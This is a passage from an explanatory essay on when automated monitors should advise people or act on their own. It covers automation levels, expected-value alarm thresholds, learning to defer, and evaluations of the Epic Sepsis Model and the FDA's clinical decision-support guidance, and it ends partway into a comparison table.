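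*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that physicians set aside time to practise without AI so that they don't lose their skills. This is plausible, since people keep other skills by practising them. However, it is unknown how much practice physicians would need, and their patients would go without any benefit the system provides during that time.

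### The clinician in the loop

Health authorities often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. In the *BMJ* article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) write that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. They call this a flawed solution because it assumes that clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex systems while looking after patients, and because it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

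The article gives the example of a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Her incentives favour accepting the warning even if she is confident in her own judgment. This problem differs from automation bias, and better explanations would not solve it.

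The experiments support much of this argument. In Jabbour's study, clinicians became less accurate with a biased model, and explanations did not restore their baseline accuracy. Clinicians in a vignette study also don't face the pressure of other patients waiting. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems working alone have outperformed people with access to the same systems on some complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that these tasks do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

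The best reply is that these results reflect badly designed oversight. Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who agree that a clinician's involvement is not enough by itself. They argue that it can protect patients if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them, and can intervene in practice. The thyroid specialist lacks real authority if she risks blame for overriding the tool but not for accepting its advice, though a hospital could change this.

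A clinician may also have evidence that the system lacks. She can examine the patient, ask questions and order another test. Participants in the used-car experiment had no such advantage, because they saw the same photographs and details as the model. The finding that people made a good model's advice worse may therefore not apply to a clinician who is seeing the patient.

The four conditions are a proposal, and Jabbour's study shows that some of them are not enough. Its participants were free to disagree with the model, but they didn't know it was biased. If the reply is right, telling them the model relied on age should have restored much of their accuracy, but the study did not test this. Someone also has to discover such a fault before warning clinicians about it. And if clinicians need a lot of time to assess each output, the system may save them little work.

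The legal scholar Nicholson Price combines parts of both positions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants them to evaluate some systems as tools that can work without constant supervision, including in places with few medical resources. But a test at a large hospital would not be enough to approve a system for a clinic with no specialist, because the system might depend on something like the scanner tag, and nobody at the clinic would be able to notice.

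## Deciding whether a monitor should advise or act

A clinic with no specialist has nobody to check a monitoring system's warnings, so the people who install the system there have to decide what it may do by itself. It can advise, giving a person information or a recommendation and letting them decide, or it can act, changing the process it monitors without waiting for anyone. The choice depends on how accurate the system is and how much harm a needless action or a delay would do.

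### Stages and levels of automation

A monitor can also gather or analyse information without advising or acting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a kitchen, a smoke sensor gathers information, and software analyses it by estimating the chance of fire from smoke and temperature. A system chooses an action when it recommends cutting the power to the stove, and carries it out when it cuts the power.

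Designers can also automate each function to a different level. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for decisions. At the lowest, a person does everything. At successively higher levels, the machine suggests one action, carries it out if a person approves, or carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time. At the highest, it decides and acts without having to inform anyone. Approval and veto lead to different results when nobody responds. If the guard is asleep, a machine that needs approval leaves the stove on, while one that allows a veto turns it off.

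Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people involved, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They use this order because automation changes people's work rather than just replacing it.

Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, propose that AI agents built on language models detect anomalies, interpret them and intervene. They observe that people still do most of the intervening in complex systems, and they argue that agents could do all three tasks faster and with knowledge from more disciplines. They reviewed the literature and did not test such an agent. One of their examples shows how hard interpretation can be. A self-driving car may correctly detect traffic lights that are switched off and being carried by a truck,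 but it should not obey them.

### When the automation fails

When automation fails and people have to take over, they tend to do worse if it had been doing more for them. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found it in 2014 when they combined 18 experiments, most of them with students, that compared more automation with less. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. The correlation averaged 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people did the task by hand.

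The effect looked strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this change, the averages were 0.68 and −0.90. This makes sense, since people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation. But only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a general rule.

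*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) later compared automation that advises with automation that acts, in an experiment where 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, it moved the aircraft by itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. The students whose automation acted took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. That delay matters more when danger develops quickly.

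It is unclear whether experts suffer the same loss. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the pattern with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and, as their title indicates, did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study was not a proper test. In an exchange with another critic, David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can predict performance in a reasonably complex system from data on simpler ones. Experts may well lose less than students because they have years of practice at the manual task, but that advantage could shrink if the automation does the task for years.

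### The threshold for acting on an alarm

Suppose that an alarm is true with probability *p*. Acting on a true alarm averts a loss *L*, and acting on a false one costs *C*. (*L* is the net figure, after subtracting the cost of the action itself.) Compared with ignoring the alarm, acting gains on average

*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If acting would prevent nine times as much harm as a needless action would cause, the monitor should act when the probability of a real problem exceeds 10%. Cutting the power to a stove does little harm, so a small chance of fire can justify it. Flooding a library requires much stronger evidence because the water would damage the books.

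In an invented example, a monitor checks a process over 100,000 intervals, of which 100 are dangerous. The detector catches 95% of the dangerous intervals and falsely alarms on 2% of the others. That makes 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so *p* is about 4.5%. Let *L* be 100 and *C* be 10, in whatever unit the operators use to count harm. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 9.1%, so the monitor should not act. Acting would yield

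0.045 × 100 − 0.955 × 10 ≈ −5.0

per alarm. The same detector would justify action if its false alarm rate fell below about 0.95%, or if danger were slightly more than twice as common.

Ignoring every alarm yields zero, but it also wastes a detector that catches nearly all the dangers. The operators could instead have a person review each alarm before anything happens. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. The delay loses 30% of the benefit, so a confirmed true alarm is worth 70 instead of 100, and each review costs 0.5. Reviewing then yields

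0.045 × 0.90 × 70 − 0.955 × 0.05 × 10 − 0.5 ≈ 1.9

per alarm. The table compares this case with two others.

| Cost of a needless action | Reviewer confirms | Act at once | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% of true alarms, 5% of false | −5.0 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 90% of true alarms, 5% of false | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| 10 | All true alarms, 80% of false | −5.0 | −5.0 |

When the cost *C* of a needless action is only 1, the monitor should act at once. The reviewer would still prevent most needless actions, but preventing them is worth less than the time and true alarms lost to review. With this reviewer, acting at once is best if *C* is below about 2.4, and review is best from there up to about 49. Above that, even the few false alarms the reviewer lets through cost too much, and the operators should ignore the alarms or buy a better detector.

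In the last row, the reviewer approves nearly everything, as people who over-rely on advice tend to do. Review is then no better than letting the monitor act, and both are worse than ignoring the monitor. The organisation would still have a record showing that a person approved every action, so operators need to measure how often their reviewers confirm false alarms to find out which row they are in.

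The reviewer could also be an AI agent of the kind Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar propose. Suppose it confirmed alarms as accurately as the careful reviewer, but lost only 1% of the benefit to delay and cost almost nothing. Review would then yield about 3.6 per alarm even with *C* at 10. But the agent can be that accurate only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector. If both respond to the same humming lamp, the agent will confirm most of the false alarms, much like the careless reviewer.

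### Choosing between a person and a machine

One can also use expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should do the whole job of detection. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion based on the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The costs, benefits and prior probability are the same for both, so only the differences in error rates favour one over the other.

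Let *b* be the base rate of danger. Suppose the person misses a share *m*₁ of dangers and falsely alarms on a share *f*₁ of harmless intervals, and write *m*₂ and *f*₂ for the machine. If both respond equally fast, the machine is the better choice when

*b* · (*m*₁ − *m*₂) · *L* > (1 − *b*) · (*f*₂ − *f*₁) · *C*.

Suppose a person watching the process would miss 30% of dangers but raise false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless intervals. With the detector from the example, the left side is 0.025. The right side is about 0.19 when *C* is 10, so the person is better, and about 0.019 when *C* is 1, so the machine is better. Even when the person is better, the time required could rule out having them watch every interval. If watching an interval adds as much loss as reviewing an alarm, watching all 100,000 adds 50,000, five times the total loss from all 100 dangers. Having a machine screen the intervals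 and a person review the alarms avoids most of the loss from watching.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. An average treats one loss of 10,000 as equal to a hundred losses of 100. An operator who could recover from each small loss but not from the large one has good reason to give the large one more weight.

### Referring uncertain cases

The worked example gives every alarm the same *p*. A detector with well-calibrated scores can do better because it gives each alarm its own probability. With *C* at 10 and the careful reviewer, acting yields 110*p* − 10 and reviewing yields 63.5*p* − 1. Ignoring the alarm is best when *p* is below about 1.6%, reviewing is best from there to about 19%, and acting is best above that. The option of review therefore raises the threshold for acting from 9% to 19%. At 15%, for example, acting is better than ignoring the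 alarm, but reviewing it first is better than either.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters, in papers from 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral to a person cost *d*. If the machine's best answer is right with probability *q*, giving that answer costs 1 − *q* on average. The machine should therefore answer when

1 − *q* ≤ *d*

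and refer the case otherwise. If *d* is 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. With *d* at 0.1, the scanner-tag classifier would diagnose patients whose tag and shadow agree, since it is 99% confident in those cases, and refer the rest. This works well at the first hospital, but at the second only 80% of its diagnoses are right. By Chow's rule it should have referred those patients too, but no one could tell that from its scores.

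The rule also treats all referrals as equally useful. A person may be excellent at some cases that a machine finds hard and hopeless at others. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains the system on records of people's decisions as well as on the right answers. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed the method further in 2020. In simplified form, training tries to minimise the average of

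(1 − *r*) · (machine's error) + *r* · (person's error + *k*)

where *r* is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is the cost of the person's time.

Suppose *k* is 0.05. In one case, the machine has an 85% chance of being right and the doctor has a 99% chance. The expected loss is 0.15 if the system keeps the case and 0.06 if it refers it, so it refers it. In another case, the machine has a 60% chance and the doctor has a 55% chance. The expected loss is 0.40 for keeping the case and 0.50 for referring it, so the system keeps it despite its low confidence. Chow's rule, with *d* at 0.2, would keep the first case and refer the second.

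Learning to defer needs many records of how people decided, and those people may leave, improve or lose their skills. Referral may also change how they decide, because a doctor who used to see every patient now sees only selected ones and may guess from the referral that the machine's confidence was low. The method also does not solve the problem of the second hospital, since it learns when to refer from the same kind of data that led the classifier to rely on the tag.

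### Keeping the judgments independent

Another arrangement does not ask people to judge a machine's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI system's answer either, breaks the tie.

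The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets tested, which included skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. Its overall advantage was 4.45 percentage points, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. The three in which it did worse came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was practically guessing.

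People's stubbornness explains much of the difference. When correct advice contradicted their own judgment, people adopted it in only 34% of cases, while an independent tiebreaker agreed with the correct AI answer in 71%. Stubbornness helped when the AI system was wrong. People who saw the wrong advice kept their own correct judgment in 80% of cases, while the tiebreaker rejected the wrong answer in only 47%. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI systems were right 77% of the time.

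This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor. The tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI system was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when the system was right. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the system's accuracy fell to about 53%, which can happen after a distribution shift. The scanner-tag classifier, for example, was 50% accurate at its second hospital.

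The comparison is also a reanalysis of existing decisions, not a trial of people working in this way. Berger and colleagues took people who had judged the same cases without AI and calculated what every possible pair would have decided. The tree used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain may come from the extra labour. A hospital could use only its most experienced doctors as the second person, which would make the extra labour more useful but more expensive.

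Using the tree for continuous monitoring would be difficult because the first person would have to judge every interval, including the 99,900 harmless ones. If people judged only the intervals with alarms, they would know that the machine had flagged each one. Operators could hide this by mixing in some intervals without alarms, but that would mean more reviews.

### Where understanding enters

All these calculations depend on *p*, which holds only under the conditions in which it was measured. Suppose a chemical plant changes its supplier, and the monitor in the worked example then falsely alarms on 10% of harmless intervals instead of 2%. *p* falls to about 0.9%, and with *C* at 1, the yield from acting falls from 3.6 to about −0.05 per alarm. A monitor authorized to act would still do so, nearly five times as often as before.

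Operators would notice so many alarms, but they would be less likely to notice if the monitor began to miss more dangers, since a missed danger produces no alarm. An engineer who knows that the monitor responds to heat from a particular reaction can ask in advance whether the new material reacts differently. Without that knowledge, nobody can tell which changes in the plant might make the monitor less reliable.

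The right action also depends on the cause of the danger. Suppose an alarm at the plant is true 20% of the time, and *L* and *C* are 100 and 10 again. Opening the cooling valve should then yield 12 per alarm. But suppose half of the true alarms come from an overheating reaction and half from a blocked outlet. Opening the valve averts the loss if the reaction is overheating. With a blocked outlet it adds 40 to the loss, because it uses up the minutes in which someone could have stopped the inflow. The average is then

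0.10 × 100 − 0.10 × 40 − 0.80 × 10 = −2.

The monitor recognises danger exactly as well as before, but acting on its alarms now does harm. In general, the value of an action is

Σ P(cause | alarm) · (value of the action given that cause)

where the sum includes "no danger" among the causes. If the operators or the monitor could tell the two dangers apart, and stopping the inflow worked as well for a blocked outlet as cooling does for an overheating reaction, the yield would return to 12. A detector that reports only "danger" is therefore a poor basis for acting, unless the same action suits every likely cause. Shutting everything down often does, though not for a ventilator that is keeping a patient alive.

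*L* is also hard to measure at a plant whose operators always open the valve, because there is no record of what happens when they leave it closed. A monitor that always acts would cause the same problem. Operators could collect the missing data by withholding the action on a few randomly chosen alarms, but only where the resulting accidents would be tolerable.

### Whether measured reliability is enough

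Understanding a system may seem unnecessary if its record is good enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks careful tests matter more than explanations, partly because medicine's theories about causes have often been wrong. He would limit each system to tasks on which its accuracy has been tested.

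Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view, computational reliabilism, in 2021. On this view, people can be justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it is reliable, even if they cannot follow that process. Evidence of reliability can come from testing, from checking that results hold up when assumptions change, from the system's history and from expert knowledge. But Durán and Jongsma do not think a result's reliability is enough to justify acting on it. A system may correctly detect a tumour in a frail patient of ninety, but that does not settle whether she should have surgery. In the threshold, reliability supports a value for *p*, while *C* and *L* depend partly on what the patient wants.

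The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use inspectable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Like Páez, she thinks an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it. She also denies that inspectable models are generally less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements rather than raw pixels. For example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use.

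London's comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. Aspirin acts on the body's chemistry, which is much the same in patients at every hospital, so a trial at one hospital is good evidence for another. But a classifier may depend on how one hospital uses its scanners. London can rightly reply that moving the classifier to a second hospital is a new use and needs a new test, but someone has to recognise that the use has changed, and the change may be as small as a new scanner.

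One difficulty with Rudin's proposal is that people can read a model without understanding what it relies on, as with the two weights of the scanner-tag classifier. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported that people who saw the workings of a simple model for apartment prices were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who didn't, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The better argument for inspectable models is that a few specialists can examine them before anyone relies on them.

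The rarer the danger, the longer it takes to show that a monitor detects it reliably. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of dangers, it has to catch 59 in a row. In the worked example, 59 dangers occur in about 59,000 intervals. A plant with one serious incident every two years would need 118 years, and its operators would replace the equipment several times before then. Because the plant's record can never be long enough, the operators have to rely on staged tests and on knowing why the regularity indicates danger. They also need that knowledge to judge whether a staged test resembles a real incident.

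The requirement is far weaker when a needless action does little harm. Operators can measure the false alarm rate quickly, because nearly all their data come from harmless intervals. With the figures from the worked example and *C* at 1, acting is better than doing nothing as long as the detector catches more than 20% of dangers. Catching two realistic dangers out of two is fairly good evidence that it does, since a detector at or below 20% would do this at most 4% of the time. With *C* at 10, the same false alarms would outweigh the benefit even if the detector caught every danger, so no evidence about its catch rate could justify letting it act.

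## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which monitors patients' electronic records and alerts doctors and nurses when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model only advises staff and never acts by itself. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), sepsis is responsible for a third of hospital deaths in the US, and early treatment is key to survival. An alert that comes before anyone notices the illness could therefore save many lives.

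### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems, which makes the record software that many American hospitals use, released the first version of the model in 2018. This version is a logistic regression, like the scanner-tag classifier but with many more inputs. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic details, laboratory results, radiology and medication among them. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Such codes can show that a patient had sepsis during a hospital stay but are a poor guide to when it began.

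The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. At the two Houston emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the threshold was 6. When a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, a pop-up interrupted them. After an alert, the clinician is meant to reassess the patient and, if sepsis seems likely, order tests or start treatment. The usual tests include a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, and a measurement of lactate, which tends to rise when organs are short of oxygen.

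### Evaluations of the first version

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

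At the alert threshold, the model caught about 840 of 2,552 sepsis cases (33%), and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It must therefore have raised alerts in about 7,000 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught 18% of the cases.

These results differ from Epic's partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. One of the study's authors told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are an imprecise definition of sepsis and not one that matters to hospitals or patients. The difference in timing is more important, because a warning is useful only if it comes early enough.

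The Houston study looked directly at timing in 145,885 visits from 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. In 550 of those, the patient developed sepsis within the next six hours, so the positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay it was 31.4%, because 2,253 of the patients with alerts had sepsis at some point. The lower figure counts an alert as false if the patient already had sepsis or developed it more than six hours later. By the six-hour standard, simulated random alerts were right 0.4% of the time, so the model was detecting something.

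In half of the 2,253 cases, however, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero. Some of the delay may come from the pop-up, which nobody sees until they open the chart. The paper also gives two different figures for the number of patients who developed sepsis within six hours of an alert, 550 in one place and 1,126 in another. The second figure would raise the positive predictive value to about 16%.

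### Predicting what clinicians already suspect

A score can predict sepsis well and still be useless as a warning if it rises only after clinicians have begun to suspect the illness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this with the records of about 77,000 patients at the University of Michigan. They cut off the data at different moments and checked how well the scores up to that moment separated patients with sepsis from the others. Kennedy, in *Epic Sepsis Model Predictions May Have Limited Clinical Utility*, gives the results:

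| Scores included | Patients ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

These percentages are AUCs, so 53% is barely better than guessing. When the researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians had recognised the illness, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

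Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis orders a blood culture and prescribes antibiotics. These orders enter the record, and the model can learn that patients who have them tend to have sepsis.

An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that doctors order a blood culture for 45 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that only checks for the order would catch 90% of the cases, and 32% of its alerts would be true. If *s* is the share of sepsis patients with an order and *f* is the share of other patients with one, then, counting ties as half,

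AUC = (1 + *s* − *f*) / 2

which is 0.90 here. But a minute before the doctors place their orders, every patient has the same score, and the AUC is 0.5. The model can flag only patients whom a doctor already suspects, so its alerts avert very little harm, however often they are right.

Clever Hans had the same weakness, since he could give the right answer only if someone in front of him knew it. The usual kind of shortcut fails at a new hospital, but a model that relied on culture orders could pass a test at any number of hospitals, because doctors everywhere order cultures for patients who seem to have sepsis. It would fail if doctors came to depend on it and waited for an alert before ordering a culture, because the order that raises the score would never come.

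Patients look more ill as sepsis develops, so almost any model would do worse with earlier data. The falling figures therefore do not prove that the model relies on doctors' orders. Wiens's explanation is still likely to be at least partly right, because the first version used antibiotics as an input. The cause hardly matters to a hospital, because either way the scores were almost no help in identifying patients with sepsis until a clinician suspected it.

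*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic had answered earlier criticism of late alerts by pointing out that each hospital sets its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts. This is true, but it doesn't answer the Michigan result, because the AUC takes every threshold into account. At an AUC of 0.53, a lower threshold would flag patients with and without sepsis at nearly the same rate.

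### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. (Andrew Wong also led the 2021 study.) At each system, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

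| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

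The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. The old version's AUCs on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The new version also did much better on the kind of test the old one had failed in Michigan. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, it was typically hours ahead of the clinicians.

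This is good evidence that the new version can give a real warning, but three features of the study may make the results look better than they are. First, the study leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores then. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

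The definition of sepsis causes another problem. The study used the common Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ damage together with a suspected infection, and it counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the study therefore counted the patient as not having it and any alert as false. Epic also trains the new version on this definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. So even a model that warns hours ahead may be predicting, in part, whom doctors will decide to treat.

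Finally, doctors received the alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its earlier level.

### Alert burden

A system with a higher AUC can still raise mostly false alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four systems, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. At Michigan, the study's threshold would flag about 50 patients a day, of whom about seven would develop sepsis.

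Staff may see many more alerts than this, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When every alert was counted, there were 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for each case that began within four hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a patient for a set period, such as eight hours. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

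Whether this burden is acceptable depends on how staff respond to an alert. If only one alert in 21 to 35 is correct, the threshold for acting in the previous section implies that a response is worthwhile only if, when the alert is correct, it prevents at least 20 to 34 times as much harm as a needless response causes. A quick look by a nurse at the bedside could easily meet this condition. Giving antibiotics to every flagged patient might not, because the drugs have side effects and wide use encourages resistant bacteria. Wong and colleagues suggest bedside checks and team meetings to sort true alerts from false ones.

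Even quick checks add up, and staff who find nothing in most of them may stop looking carefully, which is known as alert fatigue. Ostermayer and colleagues point out that alerts about illnesses the doctor already knows about also contribute to it. A validation study may count these alerts as true, so the positive predictive value can overstate how many alerts give staff new information.

A 2026 review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson replied that these studies had mostly tested first-generation models, and pointed to the validation at four health systems, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The reply is fair about accuracy, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old version of the sepsis model in August 2025.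 The validation Epic cites also comes with a warning about low positive predictive value and a heavy alert burden.

### Whether the alerts save lives

An accurate early alert saves a life only if someone responds to it and the response helps. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, compares outcomes at one health system before and after clinicians could see the model's output. The earlier period, from June 2023 to August 2024, included 86,884 hospital stays, and the later period, which ended on 26 December 2024, included 14,254. The researchers trained models on data from the earlier period to estimate what the outcomes in the later period would have been without the tool.

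The expected in-hospital death rate was 1.82%, and the actual rate was 1.21%, or about 172 deaths instead of 259. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than expected. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group of similar hospitals without the tool over the same months. Anything else that changed in August 2024, such as staffing or the mix of patients, could have contributed.

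The season may also have mattered. The earlier period included a whole winter, while the later period ended before January and February, when respiratory infections are often at their worst. The expected death rate comes from a trained model, which can adjust for differences between the periods only if the records reflect them. If patients in the later period were healthier in ways the records did not capture, the expected rate would have been too high.

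The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Deaths from all causes were a third lower than expected. If sepsis causes about a third of hospital deaths, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of them to explain the whole difference. According to Kennedy, mortality fell 17% after the University of California San Diego introduced a different sepsis tool, COMPOSER. Sepsis was also less common in the later period. Early treatment might stop some infections from turning into sepsis, but a healthier group of patients would produce the same result.

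The study is therefore weak evidence that the alerts saved lives, although it gives some reassurance that they did not greatly increase deaths or the needless use of antibiotics. A health system could get much better evidence by introducing the alerts at hospitals or wards in random order and using those still waiting as a comparison. Randomised studies of sepsis alerts are feasible. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published one in 2022, in which doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department received warnings meant to get antibiotics to patients sooner. A trial large enough to measure the effect on deaths would need far more patients, but hundreds of hospitals already use Epic's model.

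### The FDA's guidance

US law treats some decision support software as a medical device and exempts the rest, depending partly on whether clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created the exemption and set four criteria for it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, differs from the 6 January version only in removing leftover references to time-critical decisions.

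Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show what is known and unknown about the patient. An alert that displayed its inputs could help with the problem that Kamran and colleagues found. A doctor who saw that her own order for a blood culture had raised the score would know that the alert contained no new information.

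Time-critical use counts against an exemption because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the reasons. The FDA adds that automation bias grows when people have to act urgently. Until January 2026, the agency also considered urgency under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a clinician's judgment or gives a specific diagnosis or instruction. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion.

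The change does not affect sepsis alarms. The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, because such software fails both the third and the fourth criteria. The FDA's 2022 guidance had already put sepsis prediction tools in this category, as TechTarget reported. If clinicians cannot review the software's reasons in time, the FDA oversees it as a device, which can include a review before it goes on sale, but does not ban it. The guidance is not legally binding, although the criteria it interprets are law.

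The FDA's other examples give little support to a developer who argues that an alarm several hours ahead of the clinicians leaves plenty of time to look at a chart. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

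## Who may act in reactors, aircraft, public places and AI services

A sepsis alarm leaves the decision to a clinician, and US regulators treat such software more strictly, partly because the clinician has little time to check it. When a nuclear reactor overheats or a fighter jet dives towards the ground, a person may have no time to check anything, so engineers let a machine act. The table compares these and other systems using the same four questions.

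| System | What it detects | Time to respond | Can anyone undo the action? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
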